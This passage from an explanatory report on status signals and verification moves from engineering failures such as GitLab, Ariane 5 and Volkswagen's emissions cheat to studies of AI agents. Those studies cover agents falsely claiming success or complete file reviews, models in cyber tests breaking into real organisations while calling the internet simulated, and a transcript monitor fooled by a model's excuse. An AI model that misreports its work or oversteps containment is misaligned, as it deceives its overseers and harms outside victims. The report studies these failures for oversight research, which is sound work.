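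GitLab avoided a larger loss because the same engineer happened to have copied the database by hand for a different job about six hours before the deletion. GitLab permanently lost changes made between 5:20 p.m. and midnight. It estimated that this affected about 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. The stored code was safe.

One remedy is for the backup program to send a notice each time it succeeds, instead of when it fails, and for a separate monitor to raise an alarm when a notice is missing. A broken program and a blocked email then both cause an alarm. But the program may report success after writing an empty file. Comparing the file's size with the database's would catch a backup of a few bytes, but not one of the right size with damaged contents.

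Restoring the backup tests the contents too. *SQL Server DBA's Guide to the Gitlab Outage* (2017), by the database consultancy Brent Ozar Unlimited, recommends automatically loading each copy onto a second server and checking the database there. It adds that this is rare because of the cost of licences and staff time, and that error emails about such copies often go to a different team than the one responsible for the database.

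A successful trial restoration shows only that the restored copy works. If the backups break the next day, nobody will know until the next trial. Keeping the last copy that passed limits the loss to about a week of changes if trials are weekly. The trial should use a separate server, because restoring onto the live one could overwrite good data with bad.

### Ariane 5 Flight 501

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence, broke up and exploded at about 3,700 metres, according to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996). The system supplying its navigation data had correctly detected its own failure, but the main computer processed the error message as a measurement.

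Two inertial reference units, one active and one in reserve, tracked the rocket's movement and orientation. Both ran the same software, which failed when a number was too large for the space assigned to store it. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) describes the units as failing simultaneously, so the reserve gave no protection against this common-cause failure.

The active unit then sent a diagnostic pattern over the connection that normally carried flight data. The main computer processed the pattern as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a large error in the rocket's direction that did not exist. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from the airflow, the resulting aerodynamic forces tore off its boosters, and the self-destruct system fired.

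The basic remedy is to send a separate validity marker with each measurement and program the receiver to ignore any value not marked valid. The receiver can also reject readings that imply a physically impossible movement. Neither check catches a wrong value that is plausible and marked valid.

The receiver must then have something safe to do without a reading. A machine on the ground can often stop, but a rocket in flight can't. If Flight 501's main computer had ignored the diagnostic data, the nozzles wouldn't have swung wildly, but the computer would still have had no current information about the rocket's direction. Designers can have the computer hold its last good course for a moment, or have a partly faulty unit keep sending its best estimate, marked as doubtful. The second option might have worked on Flight 501, because the calculation that failed served no purpose after lift-off.

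### Showing "unknown"

Many programs start with a status of "OK" and change it only when they detect an error. A program that never runs its checks will therefore show "OK" indefinitely. If the status starts as "unknown" and changes to "OK" only after a successful check, the same fault leaves it at "unknown". The status should also return to "unknown" after a set time, so that one successful check doesn't keep it at "OK" indefinitely.

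Each reading needs a time stamp to show whether it is current. During the 2003 blackout, FirstEnergy's paper charts kept scrolling after both servers failed, and the pens drew a flat line at the last valid value. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found no sign that any operator noticed. The regional coordinator had a similar problem because one of its monitoring tools used outage data that nobody was required to update in real time. After the first FirstEnergy line failed, the tool still treated that line as working and did not predict the overload that followed.

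According to NERC, control-room procedures may flag problems such as readings that have not changed within a set period, values outside the expected range and values entered by hand. The display can mark them with a colour or symbol.

The time limit for marking a silent sensor's reading "unknown" is a compromise between false alarms and delay. If a sensor reports every ten seconds and the network loses 1 message in 100, a display that marks the reading "unknown" after one missed message would do so needlessly about 86 times a day, and people would learn to ignore it. Waiting for three missed messages in a row would reduce this to about three times a year if the losses are independent, but would mean a 30-second delay.

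The time stamp has to come from the sensor. If a computer along the way adds it when passing the value on, an old reading looks new. Even a correct time stamp shows only when the sensor took the reading, not whether the reading is right. The stuck gauge at Buncefield could have sent the same wrong level all night, each time with a new time stamp.

### Processors that calculate wrongly

The remedies described so far assume that the computer running them calculates correctly. In 2021 engineers at Google and at Facebook, now Meta, separately published papers on processors in their data centres that sometimes calculated incorrectly. In this failure, called *silent data corruption*, a processor produces a wrong result and the program continues as if it were right. A manufacturing defect may affect only certain operations on one core (one of the processor's calculating units), so the processor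 can pass its start-up test and do most of its work correctly.

Even a low defect rate matters in a large system. As an invented example, if 1 processor in 2,000 had such a defect, a job using 1,000 processors would have about a 39 per cent chance of including at least one defective processor.

Repeating a calculation on the same core may give the same wrong answer. Repeating it on another processor is a better check, but it doubles the work. Some results take less work to verify. After compressing a file, for instance, a program can expand it on another processor and compare the output with the original. A checksum calculated after the error would not reveal it, because the checksum would match the wrong result.

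Operators can also take processors out of service and run test programs on them. Like any proof test, these programs find only the faults they exercise. A defect that appears only at a particular temperature or with particular numbers may go undetected and recur when the processor returns to service.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

Software written to deceive can behave differently when someone is checking it, which a broken sensor doesn't usually do. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had fitted diesel cars with software that detected the official emissions test. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test but reduced their effect in ordinary driving, when the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides than the rules allowed.

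The laboratory instruments measured the exhaust correctly, but the conclusion that the cars would behave the same way on the road was false. Repeating the official test could not have corrected this error, because a compliant car and one rigged for the test would both pass.

Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by fitting portable instruments to cars and measuring the exhaust as they drove. Their check was independent because Volkswagen did not control the equipment and because the software did not recognise the drive as a test. The second reason mattered more, since a separate laboratory following the official procedure would have got the same clean result.

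Road measurements are harder to interpret than laboratory ones because hills, weather, traffic and driving style all affect emissions. A high reading might therefore have an innocent explanation, and it doesn't show whether anyone intended it. In this case, American regulators pressed the company to explain the gap before it admitted what the software did. Attackers who break into a system can also falsify its readings, so there too the check should use a source they don't control.

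On-road checks also lose their value if a car's software can recognise them. A fixed route, a standard starting procedure or the extra weight of the instruments could each reveal the check. Inspectors can vary the route and timing, or measure passing cars from the roadside, which leaves no equipment on board for the software to detect. A roadside instrument measures each car only for a moment, so inspectors need readings from many cars of the same model to distinguish a design intended to cheat from a few badly maintained cars.

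## What AI agents report about their own work

An AI agent can mislead the person it works for even if nobody designed it to, unlike Volkswagen's software, which the company designed to mislead whoever tested its cars. An *AI agent* is a language model (a program trained to generate text) that uses software tools to take actions over many steps, such as editing files, running commands or changing a customer's booking. When it stops, it usually writes a message about what it has done, and that message is often the only status signal its user reads.

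An ordinary status signal has a fixed source, so anyone with the wiring diagram for the light at Three Mile Island could have worked out which faults it would miss. The word "done" in an AI agent's message has no fixed source because the model generates it from the text available, including its instructions, its earlier messages and the output of its tools. If that text contains the result of a good check, "done" may depend on the check. If the agent checked nothing, the model can still write "done" because reports on finished work usually end that way. The two messages can be identical, so a reader has to look at the record of the agent's actions to tell them apart.

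### A repair that created no tables

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, describe a case from a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents:

1. A developer reported errors caused by missing tables in a database.
2. The agent added code that called a set-up routine, which was supposed to create the tables.
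3. The agent reported that this "ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program look for them.
4. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors.
5. When the developer challenged the report, the agent looked at the set-up routine again. The routine discarded every block of database commands, because each block began with a comment.

The agent had changed the code, but it reported the expected result of the change as if it had happened. The end-to-end argument implies checking the database itself, where a single query after a restart would have shown that the tables were still missing.

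Other reports in the collection went wrong in ways that resemble the instrument failures in earlier sections:

| Evidence the agent had | What it reported | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 225 tests passed, and the agent had uploaded the code | "Done" | The code had gone to the wrong repository |
| The live service was healthy | The new version was "deployed and healthy" | The result was for the old version, which was still running |
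| The summary line from a code checker, with the rest of the output filtered out | "All clean" | The summary can appear alongside errors, and a later check found one |
| A software plug-in started in a test with a stand-in for the real service | The plug-in should "start normally" | It hung when the user tried it |

The tests had passed and the service was healthy, so someone who asked only about those would have received a true answer. But the agent also drew a conclusion that these facts did not support.

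These cases came from conversations in which a user objected and the agent admitted the problem, so they can't show how common such reports are. To estimate that, Yang and colleagues sampled other sessions at random and compared 435 work reports with the records of the work. Of these reports, 162 (37 per cent) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 contained two or more.

"Unfaithful" covers claims that the records contradict or don't fully support, so some unfaithful claims may have been true. A report can also contain many claims, and a miscounted to-do list counts the same as a failed repair. The 37 per cent figure is therefore not the share of tasks that failed.

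### False success in customer service

*False success* is an agent's claim to have completed a task when the environment shows that it did not. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured it in 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations across eight model families. After each conversation, a program compared the final state of the system with the correct one, so the result didn't depend on what the agent wrote.

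The agents failed in 1,730 runs. Advani sorted the closing messages of these runs by whether they contained phrases such as "successfully" or phrases such as "I'm unable to". In a sample of 200, human judgement agreed with this sorting 91.5 per cent of the time.

The last column of the table below shows the estimated share of success reports that were false, assuming that every successful run ended with a report of success. If some successful runs ended without one, the true figures are higher.

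| Type of task | Runs | Failed | False success, as a share of failures | Risk of failure after a report of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 22% | 45% | 11% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 22% | 47% | 12% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 11% | 3% | 0.4% |

When an agent reported success, the risk of failure fell to roughly half in the airline and retail tasks and to about a twenty-sixth in the telecom tasks. The simulated customer in the telecom tasks could also act on the system and see its state, while only the agent could change anything in the other two. This difference suggests that agents make fewer false claims when someone else can see the result.

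Advani does not claim to have proved this. Only one of the three types of task gave the customer this access, and it produced only 15 false successes. The telecom tasks also differ from the others because they involve troubleshooting devices. Advani counts a transfer to a human as an honest failure, and an agent may transfer a customer with a broken phone more readily than one who wants a refund. A better test would run the same tasks with and without the customer's access.

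False success also varied by model, making up 13 per cent of failures for GPT-5.2 and 79 per cent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before acting. In Qwen's false successes, the reasoning text contained an explanation of why the action should have worked but no check of whether it had. Such text may not reveal what a model believes.

Some agents can't report failure. Advani also studied older results from AppWorld, a set of tasks involving personal apps. Agents end each task by writing "success" or "fail" in a database. Two of the four agent designs wrote "success" every time they finished, whether or not they had succeeded. A better model wouldn't make that entry informative if the design still allowed only one answer.

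The other two designs sometimes wrote "fail", but they wrote "success" in 76 per cent of the failed runs where they wrote anything. Those runs used models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, so the results are not a guide to agents in late 2026.

### Claims to have read every file

Advani's method needs a known correct result, which doesn't exist for much of the work people give to agents, such as reviewing documents. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) instead compares agents' reports with the record of their actions. Its test, OverclaimBench, gives an agent a set of files to review, such as the code of a billing service or a collection of mathematical proofs, and requests an account of how it scoped the review. The files are short enough for the model to take in all at once, and the agent is free to open them.

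The researchers counted a file as covered if even one line found only in that file appeared in the output of the agent's tools. By this lenient measure, agents still missed at least one file in 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs by twelve models. The 774 incomplete reviews ended in three ways:

| Report on an incomplete review | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Falsely claimed a complete review | 409 | 52.8% |
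| Didn't mention the gap | 213 | 27.5% |
| Admitted the gap | 152 | 19.6% |

Smyth and colleagues call the first two groups misleading. Together, these groups make up 80.4 per cent of the incomplete reviews, with the share ranging from 59 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 per cent for GPT-5.6-luna.

A report that admitted no gap was therefore almost no evidence that the review was complete. If all 366 complete reviews also produced reports that admitted no gap, there were 988 such reports, and 63 per cent of them followed an incomplete review, compared with 68 per cent of all reports.

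A review counted as complete if the agent covered every file, but in 17.8 per cent of those runs the agent had read less than half of the lines. Agents that skipped files but claimed a complete review missed 58 per cent of the defects the researchers had planted, against 32 per cent for agents that had covered every file.

In another experiment with six of the models, telling agents to delegate parts of the review to helper agents increased the number of complete reviews. But when a review was still incomplete, the report was misleading in 83 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

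These rates do not apply to agents' work in general. OverclaimBench has only five scenarios, and the researchers made them demanding partly because simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the scenarios mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison between models. A language model classified the reports, although it had a list of the files the agent had missed.

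Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward work for looking complete, whether or not it is, so a report that admits a gap could score lower than one that falsely claims to be complete. They did not test this explanation, but they note that OpenAI blamed false claims by an earlier model, o3, on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI reported reducing the problem by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 93.6 per cent of their incomplete reviews. The training clearly did not remove the problem, though it may have reduced it, since nobody ran o3 on the same test for comparison.

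### When agents test their own work

One remedy is for the agent to test its work before reporting, and most agents already do. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied ten agents that work by typing commands into a computer. For each run, they took four steps:

1. They found the point at which the agent first had a complete solution.
2. They repeated the agent's commands up to that point in a fresh copy of the environment.
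3. They ran the task's official test on the result.
4. They compared the outcome with what the agent's own check had concluded.

| Question | Average for the ten agents |
|---|---|
| How often did the agent check its solution? | 99.5% |
| If the solution was wrong, how often did the check find an error? | 61.4% |
| If the check found an error, how often was the solution wrong? | 92.7% |
| If the check found no error, how often was the solution right? | 51.5% |
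| If the check found a real error, how often did the agent repair it? | 49.4% |

The checks passed about 90 per cent of correct solutions but also nearly 39 per cent of wrong ones, so a pass cut the odds of an error by only a little more than half. These averages imply that about 31 per cent of all first solutions were right, compared with about 52 per cent of those that passed. As with the surgical count, a failed check was much stronger evidence of an error than a pass was of a correct solution.

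Luo and colleagues used language models to identify where each first solution was complete and the result of the agent's check, so their figures are somewhat uncertain. All ten agents also used the same supporting software, so checking may not be nearly universal in other set-ups.

An agent's check can easily have the same flaw as its solution. If the agent misunderstands the task, it may write a test based on the same misunderstanding, and the solution will pass. The plug-in test in Yang and colleagues' collection had a similar fault because it used a stand-in for the service that caused the trouble.

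Training can help. Luo and colleagues had a smaller model produce a solution and a stronger model check and repair it, then trained the smaller model on the stronger model's checks and repairs. This raised the success rates of three models by 10 to 17 percentage points. Because the training covered repair as well as checking, the gain doesn't show how much the checks themselves improved.

An agent's check can also be accurate but too early. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on repairing faults in live applications. In a special version of one task, a process outside the agent's reach restored a database fault about once a second, so no repair could last. In 17 runs of this version with a single agent set-up, the agent reported 11 times that it had resolved the fault and 6 times that it had not.

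Before each of the 11 false reports, the agent had tried writing to the database, and the write had succeeded because the fault had not yet returned. The reports were therefore overconfident but not invented. On the normal version of the task, the same set-up repaired the fault and reported it correctly all 17 times. Fu and colleagues designed the experiment to see whether a false report could fool their grading, and they present it as evidence about the grading, not about agents. The experiment also shows a weakness of testing straight after a repair, when a temporary fix is most likely to be working. A second test ten seconds later would probably have found the fault.

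In the main results, from 3,000 runs by ten models, agents made a similar mistake without this artificial obstacle. The graders watched each service for three minutes after the agent finished. In 1,638 runs the agent made every change in the reference solution, but 672 of these runs still failed. In 340 of those failures, the only problem was that the service had not recovered, often because a backlog or damaged records remained.

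Spending longer on the task did not reliably fix this. Another 329 of those runs failed a safety check, many because the agent kept making changes and spoiled its repair. Among eight models with the same range of settings, raising reasoning from the lowest setting to the highest increased the pass rate only from 39 to 44 per cent. An agent that waits and tests again without changing anything avoids the first problem and does not spoil its repair.

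### Language models as judges

A second language model can also read the record and judge whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five models in this role and scored them by *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgement.

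The best result from any judge was 0.64, and neither a checklist nor the full task specification raised it. Advani found that the judges treated confident closing language as evidence of success. Among failed runs, they were more suspicious of agents that admitted failure than of agents that falsely claimed success. A check like this tends to miss the failures that also mislead the user.

A simple program that looked for characteristic words and pairs of words did better, with an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. If staff could review one run in ten, the program would flag 72 per cent of the false successes, against 13 per cent for the best judge, but half of its alarms would be false. Its AUROC fell to about 0.7 or lower when Advani trained it on airline conversations and used it on retail ones, or the reverse. Rewriting honest admissions of failure in a confident style also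 changed its classification in roughly a fifth to a quarter of cases, because it relied on how agents write when they fail and could not check the database.

Newer judges can do much better on a related task. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra, a more recent model than any of Advani's judges. The detector splits a work report into separate claims and compares each with the record. It found 87 per cent of the unfaithful claims, and 91 per cent of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model found only 60 per cent when simply asked to find unfaithful claims, and the difference came from telling it what to compare.

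The two studies tested different judgments. Yang and colleagues' annotators used the record to decide which claims were unfaithful, so the detector could read the material that determined the answer. Advani's judges had to decide whether the task had succeeded. Advani argues that the judges had enough information but failed to use it, so a newer model might have done better there too.

Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, tested how much a judge's performance depends on what it can see. An agent repeatedly edited a web page to attract more sign-ups from simulated users. After each edit, one of three methods decided whether to keep it:

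| Who decides | Sign-ups at the best point | Sign-ups at the end |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | 95 | 77 |
| A stronger model that reads the files and the changes | 100 | 87 |
| A count of actual sign-ups | 113 | 113 |

The agent claimed that all 54 of its edits to the page were improvements, but 56 per cent of them failed to increase sign-ups or reduced them. In one run where the agent judged its own work, the first three edits raised sign-ups from the starting level of about 33 to 104. The next three lowered them to 91, and the agent accepted those as improvements too. The figures are averages of three runs.

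The stronger model accepted nine edits, four of which reduced sign-ups. It also rejected three of the eight edits that would have raised sign-ups. Its reasons were plausible, but nothing in the files showed how the simulated users would respond.

Park and Choi then changed the task to one where the judge could see success in the files, such as whether a form had an email field. The same judge now made no errors of either kind. The agent still accepted every edit, though half of them made no progress, so its own verdicts remained useless. This suggests that a capable judge can check requirements visible in the work, but needs an outside measurement when success depends on the work's effects in the world.

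The experiment was a small pilot by two independent researchers, with one model as the agent and only three runs of each method. The sign-up count's perfect record follows from the design, because that method kept only edits that raised the count. The count could also mislead. In one case the agent removed email verification and sign-ups rose, so the outside measurement recorded an improvement, although the judge had objected that the change would only add unverified users.

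### What supports trusting an agent's report

Agents often succeed, which makes even a weak report useful. In Advani's customer-service runs, they completed 82 per cent of tasks. On the same assumption as before, the risk of failure was about 18 per cent overall, but about 7 per cent when the agent reported success. If 90 per cent of the solutions in Luo and colleagues' study had been right before any check, about 95 per cent of those that passed the same check would have been right.

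An agent's warnings also deserve more trust than its assurances. In the study by Luo and colleagues, the warnings were nearly always right, so acting on one seldom wastes effort. Admissions of failure are useful too, and they are not rare. Advani classed 44 per cent of failures as honest, meaning that the agent told the customer it couldn't complete the task or passed the customer to a human. In OverclaimBench, agents that admitted a gap missed 77 per cent of the planted defects, more than any other group, so the admission was an accurate sign that the review needed more work.

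An agent's tools also leave a record, which makes some false claims easy to expose. The software that opens files can log each one, and a program can compare that log with the files the agent says it has read. This is a good check only if the agent can't alter the log. Smyth and colleagues cite a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts from one hacking incident showed clear signs of faked tool use.

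The rule for when a check is worth its cost also applies here. In one of Advani's examples, an airline agent reports a $686 refund that is not in the database. If such a report has an 11 per cent chance of being false and the loss is the full amount, a lookup that always reveals the missing refund saves about $75 on average. That easily justifies an automatic database query, but not a $100 investigation. At the 0.4 per cent risk for the telecom tasks, the lookup would save about $3, which is still more than a query is likely to cost.

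Relying on users to notice false reports is a poor substitute for an independent check. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), 73 experienced users rated various ways that agents fail their users, and considered the most severe failures the hardest to notice. Even when users noticed a false report in the cases that Yang and colleagues traced, correcting it took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and nearly 13 minutes of the agent's working time.

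## Containment labels and internal signals in AI systems

People can compare an AI agent's report with the record of its work only after the work is done. That is too late when testing whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, because a break-in at a real company can't be undone. Developers therefore run these tests in a *sandbox*, a computing environment that should have no route to outside systems. In the protected state, nothing the model does can affect anyone outside the test. A *containment label* is a statement that the sandbox is sealed, such as a line in a configuration file, a contractor's assurance or a sentence in the model's instructions.

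In 2026 the AI company Anthropic discovered that several of its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests that carried a false containment label.

### The "no internet access" prompts

Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model reads a fictional scenario and has to break into a target machine to find secret information, called the flag. The models ran without the cyber safeguards in Anthropic's released products, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do. Irregular, an outside company, built the test environments.

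According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompts stated that the environment was a simulation and that the model had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, machines in the exercises did have internet access, and neither company knew until late July. Anthropic's alignment assessment of September 2026 describes four incidents:

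| Model | What it did outside the exercise | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside machines installed, then used a leaked password to enter a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four separate runs | Attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional target, and in at least one run deleted a user's account | The company's system stopped responding |
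| An internal research model | Broke into an unrelated organisation's system after its own target shut down | The model recognised a real company and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outside organisation's machine after losing contact with its target | The model reached its limit on text |

The light at Three Mile Island changed when the power did, but the prompt contained the same sentence whether the network was open or closed. The sentence therefore had a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it gave no evidence about the network's state. It recorded what the people who wrote it thought they had arranged. The model relied on the same mistaken assumption as the staff, so a statement from the model that it was offline did not confirm that it was.

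A program inside the sandbox could easily have tested the label by trying to reach an outside address before each run. But the internal research model reached the internet through the machines it was told to attack, so a test from its own starting point might have found no connection. A test before the run might also have been too early, since the runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours and that model began looking elsewhere when its target shut down automatically after 24 hours. Monitoring outgoing traffic throughout the run would have addressed both problems.

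In the Opus 4.6 exercise, a misconfiguration also disabled the exit command. The model had accidentally cut off its own target, which made the task impossible. It tried to give up, then tried seven more times during the run. When Anthropic later replayed the internal research model's run with a working exit and a promise of no penalty, that model always gave up within four turns of finding its target gone.

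### What the first review missed

Anthropic began looking for such cases on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. An AI agent searched the transcripts of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have had internet access. By 24 July, Anthropic had found three incidents, involving six runs. Two of the three affected organisations had not noticed the intrusions when Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third when it published its findings on 30 July.

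The search had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while gathering material for METR, which it had asked to investigate independently. They contained the fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. The July report had dated the earliest incidents to April.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

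The scan found all four known incidents, which is a useful but small test. A scan that missed half of all such incidents would still find four out of four about 1 time in 16. Anthropic also knew what these four looked like when it designed the scan, so they were easier to find than unfamiliar incidents would be. A Claude model did the second stage and could in principle accept the same excuses as the models it was reviewing, though it did not do so in the four known cases.

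### Inferring beliefs from the chain of thought

The July report based its account of what the models believed on their chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it acts. Because the models repeatedly called the internet a simulation in this text, Anthropic concluded that they had believed, "arguably reasonably", that it was one. It judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models.

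In September Anthropic wrote that it should not have made that claim so definitely "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is doing, and to recklessness in pursuing a task.

Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and unacceptable. It then decided that the internet it was using was simulated, partly because it did not recognise the real organisations that certified its connections, and partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. When security companies' scanners installed the package, it described them as scripted actors in the exercise.

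The model had some grounds for its conclusion, since the prompt supported it and cybersecurity exercises often include realistic detail. But even strong trust in a label should give way to enough contrary evidence. Suppose the model starts with a 1 in 1,000 chance that the connection is real, and each new observation is independent and ten times as likely on the real internet as in a replica. Three observations raise the chance to about 50 per cent, and five raise it to about 99 per cent.

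Realistic details may not be independent of one another, because someone who builds one realistic feature into a replica has probably built others. Mythos 5 went further and treated realistic details as signs of a "very elaborate" simulation. If realism is evidence for a simulation, almost nothing can be evidence against one, as in what Titelbaum calls no-lose investigations.

To find out whether the stated belief explained the actions, Anthropic used *resampling*:

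1. Researchers cut the transcript off at a chosen point.
2. They edited the latest evidence, for example to make it clearer that a system was real.
3. They let the model continue from there many times.
4. Another language model judged whether it still took the action in question.

| Change to Mythos 5's transcript | Result |
|---|---|
| Clearer evidence of a real system, just before it committed to the package | It noted that the target might be real about 88% of the time, up from 11%, but still acted outside the sandbox about 45% of the time, as before |
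| A line stating outright that the system was on the public internet and was not a replica | It never uploaded the package by the original route, but looked for a simulated alternative 22% of the time |
| A reminder of the permitted targets immediately before its next action | It stopped at once 90% of the time |
| The same reminder three turns earlier | It stopped 40% of the time |

If the model had continued because it believed the internet was simulated, weakening that belief should have made it stop more often. It didn't, so the chain of thought was poor evidence of why the model acted. However, an unambiguous statement about whether the internet was simulated did change the model's behaviour. The 88 per cent also includes remarks that the target might be real, which fall short of accepting that it was.

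Anthropic also showed the evidence from the run, one piece at a time, to fresh copies of Mythos 5 without the earlier context, which judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly identified the systems as real in only 1 per cent of its actions. Part of this gap may be justified, because the model in the run had a prompt stating that everything was simulated and the fresh copies did not. The comparison shows that the model could recognise the evidence, but not how much of its failure to do so during the run came from bias.

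The model's answers to questions are harder to excuse. When a researcher asked how likely it was that its target was real outside infrastructure, the model said 5 per cent. The researcher then asked why it was going ahead anyway, and it lowered the figure to 1–2 per cent or less, although it had seen no new evidence. More generally, when the model admitted some chance of real harm and researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56 per cent of the time and stopped or limited its actions only 7 per cent of the time.

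The experiments also made one result in the July report less reassuring. The internal research model, the most recent of the three, had stopped after identifying its target as real. But when Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. If each stretch of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping, it would stop within 100 actions about 43 per cent of the time. If a model that continues once tends to keep going, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

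These replays have limits. Edited transcripts can't reproduce the original environment exactly, and the model starts from a history in which it has already misbehaved. Language models also did most of the classification. Anthropic is more confident in differences between conditions than in any single percentage, because a classifier error is likely to affect both conditions.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar pattern in one of its own tests in July. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept the code (AISI, 2026). The attempt caused no real-world harm. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, so an unnoticed connection was not the cause.

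AISI then gave the model a summary of its actions and repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person who was not part of the test. According to The Indian Express's *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, this did not reduce the rate of attacks. The model often agreed that the attack would be harmful and then carried it out. When it was wrong about the target, it always mistook real people for simulated ones.

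The behaviour varies a good deal between models. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the AISI incident from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack 83 per cent of the time, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models.

### Signs of doubt inside the model

A language model computes its output using internal numbers called *activations*, which change as it processes text. Anthropic used two tools to search these activations for doubts that Mythos 5 had not written down. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before a given word, such as "perhaps". The natural language autoencoder turns activations into a paragraph of explanation.

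With the template lens, signs of uncertainty appeared at 11.6 per cent of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2 per cent in a matched set of other text. The autoencoder produced an explanation suggesting that the environment was real for 44 of the 234 actions (19 per cent) in which the model called it simulated.

Both results suggest hidden doubt, but neither is strong evidence. The difference of 3.4 percentage points is small. Interpreting the 19 per cent requires knowing how often the autoencoder produces such explanations when a model has no doubts, especially since Anthropic warns that the autoencoder can make things up.

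Anthropic also applied the autoencoder to 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 had described its actions as harmless and its environment as simulated. In 103 of them (4 per cent), the tool repeatedly produced phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". Such phrases may mean that the model was making excuses, or they may only describe the text, since the model was writing an argument for continuing. Anthropic calls the evidence from both tools inconclusive on its own.

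The same kind of signal was slightly more informative in the internal research model. It appeared in 10 of 210 answers in which the model said it would not attack a real target and then carried on anyway, while Anthropic found no reliable signal in answers where the model accepted that its targets were real and stopped. However, the signal was still absent from about 95 per cent of the answers where the model carried on.

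### A monitor that believed the excuse

Anthropic also uses language models to review transcripts for dangerous behaviour. It tested one of these monitors, built on Claude Opus 4.8, on the three incidents it had studied in depth. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions and would probably have missed the incident. The chain of thought led it to classify the environment as simulated and the activity as therefore allowed. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent.

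This is a common-cause failure. The argument that accompanied the model's harmful actions also caused the check on them to fail, even though a separate model did the checking. Removing the argument made the check more independent but left the monitor with less information.

Removing the chain of thought from the monitor's input doesn't always improve it. The monitor would have caught the internal research model's intrusion, but probably only because the model noticed the harm it had done and wrote about it. Its actions alone showed little evidence of harm. A monitor that reads the reasoning and one that doesn't therefore cover different cases, and responding to an alarm from either would have caught both incidents. The monitor would also have caught the Opus 4.7 incident, flagging about half of the actions during the attack. But flag rates on three known attacks don't show how many false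 alarms either version would raise on harmless work.

Another monitor, used in Anthropic's coding product, checks each proposed action before it runs. It would have blocked 66 per cent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 per cent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 per cent of the internal research model's. Anthropic suggests that the internal model's run looked unusually like an ordinary exercise, and the monitor had instructions not to block intended exercise activity. If so, the incorrect label would also have led the monitor to allow activity that was permissible only inside a sealed exercise.

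### What each internal signal can show

People can evaluate a model's self-reports, its chain of thought and readings of its activations the same way they would evaluate a gauge. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to recognise a particular pattern in a model's activations.

| Signal | What it reads | What people have compared it with | How it can go wrong along with the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
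| Self-report | The model's answer to a question | Its actions in replays and its other answers | The same model writes the answer after reading the same misleading history |
| Chain of thought | The text written before an action | Actions after researchers change the evidence or the text | One biased argument can lead to both the action and the explanation |
| Probe | Patterns in the activations | Examples that people have labelled | If the model is sincerely mistaken, its activations may reflect the mistake |

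Mythos 5's self-reports depended on how the researchers asked, which makes them hard to use for oversight. The model acknowledged possible real-world harm 13 per cent of the time when answering normally and 27 per cent of the time when the question described the answer as a private note that operators would not read.

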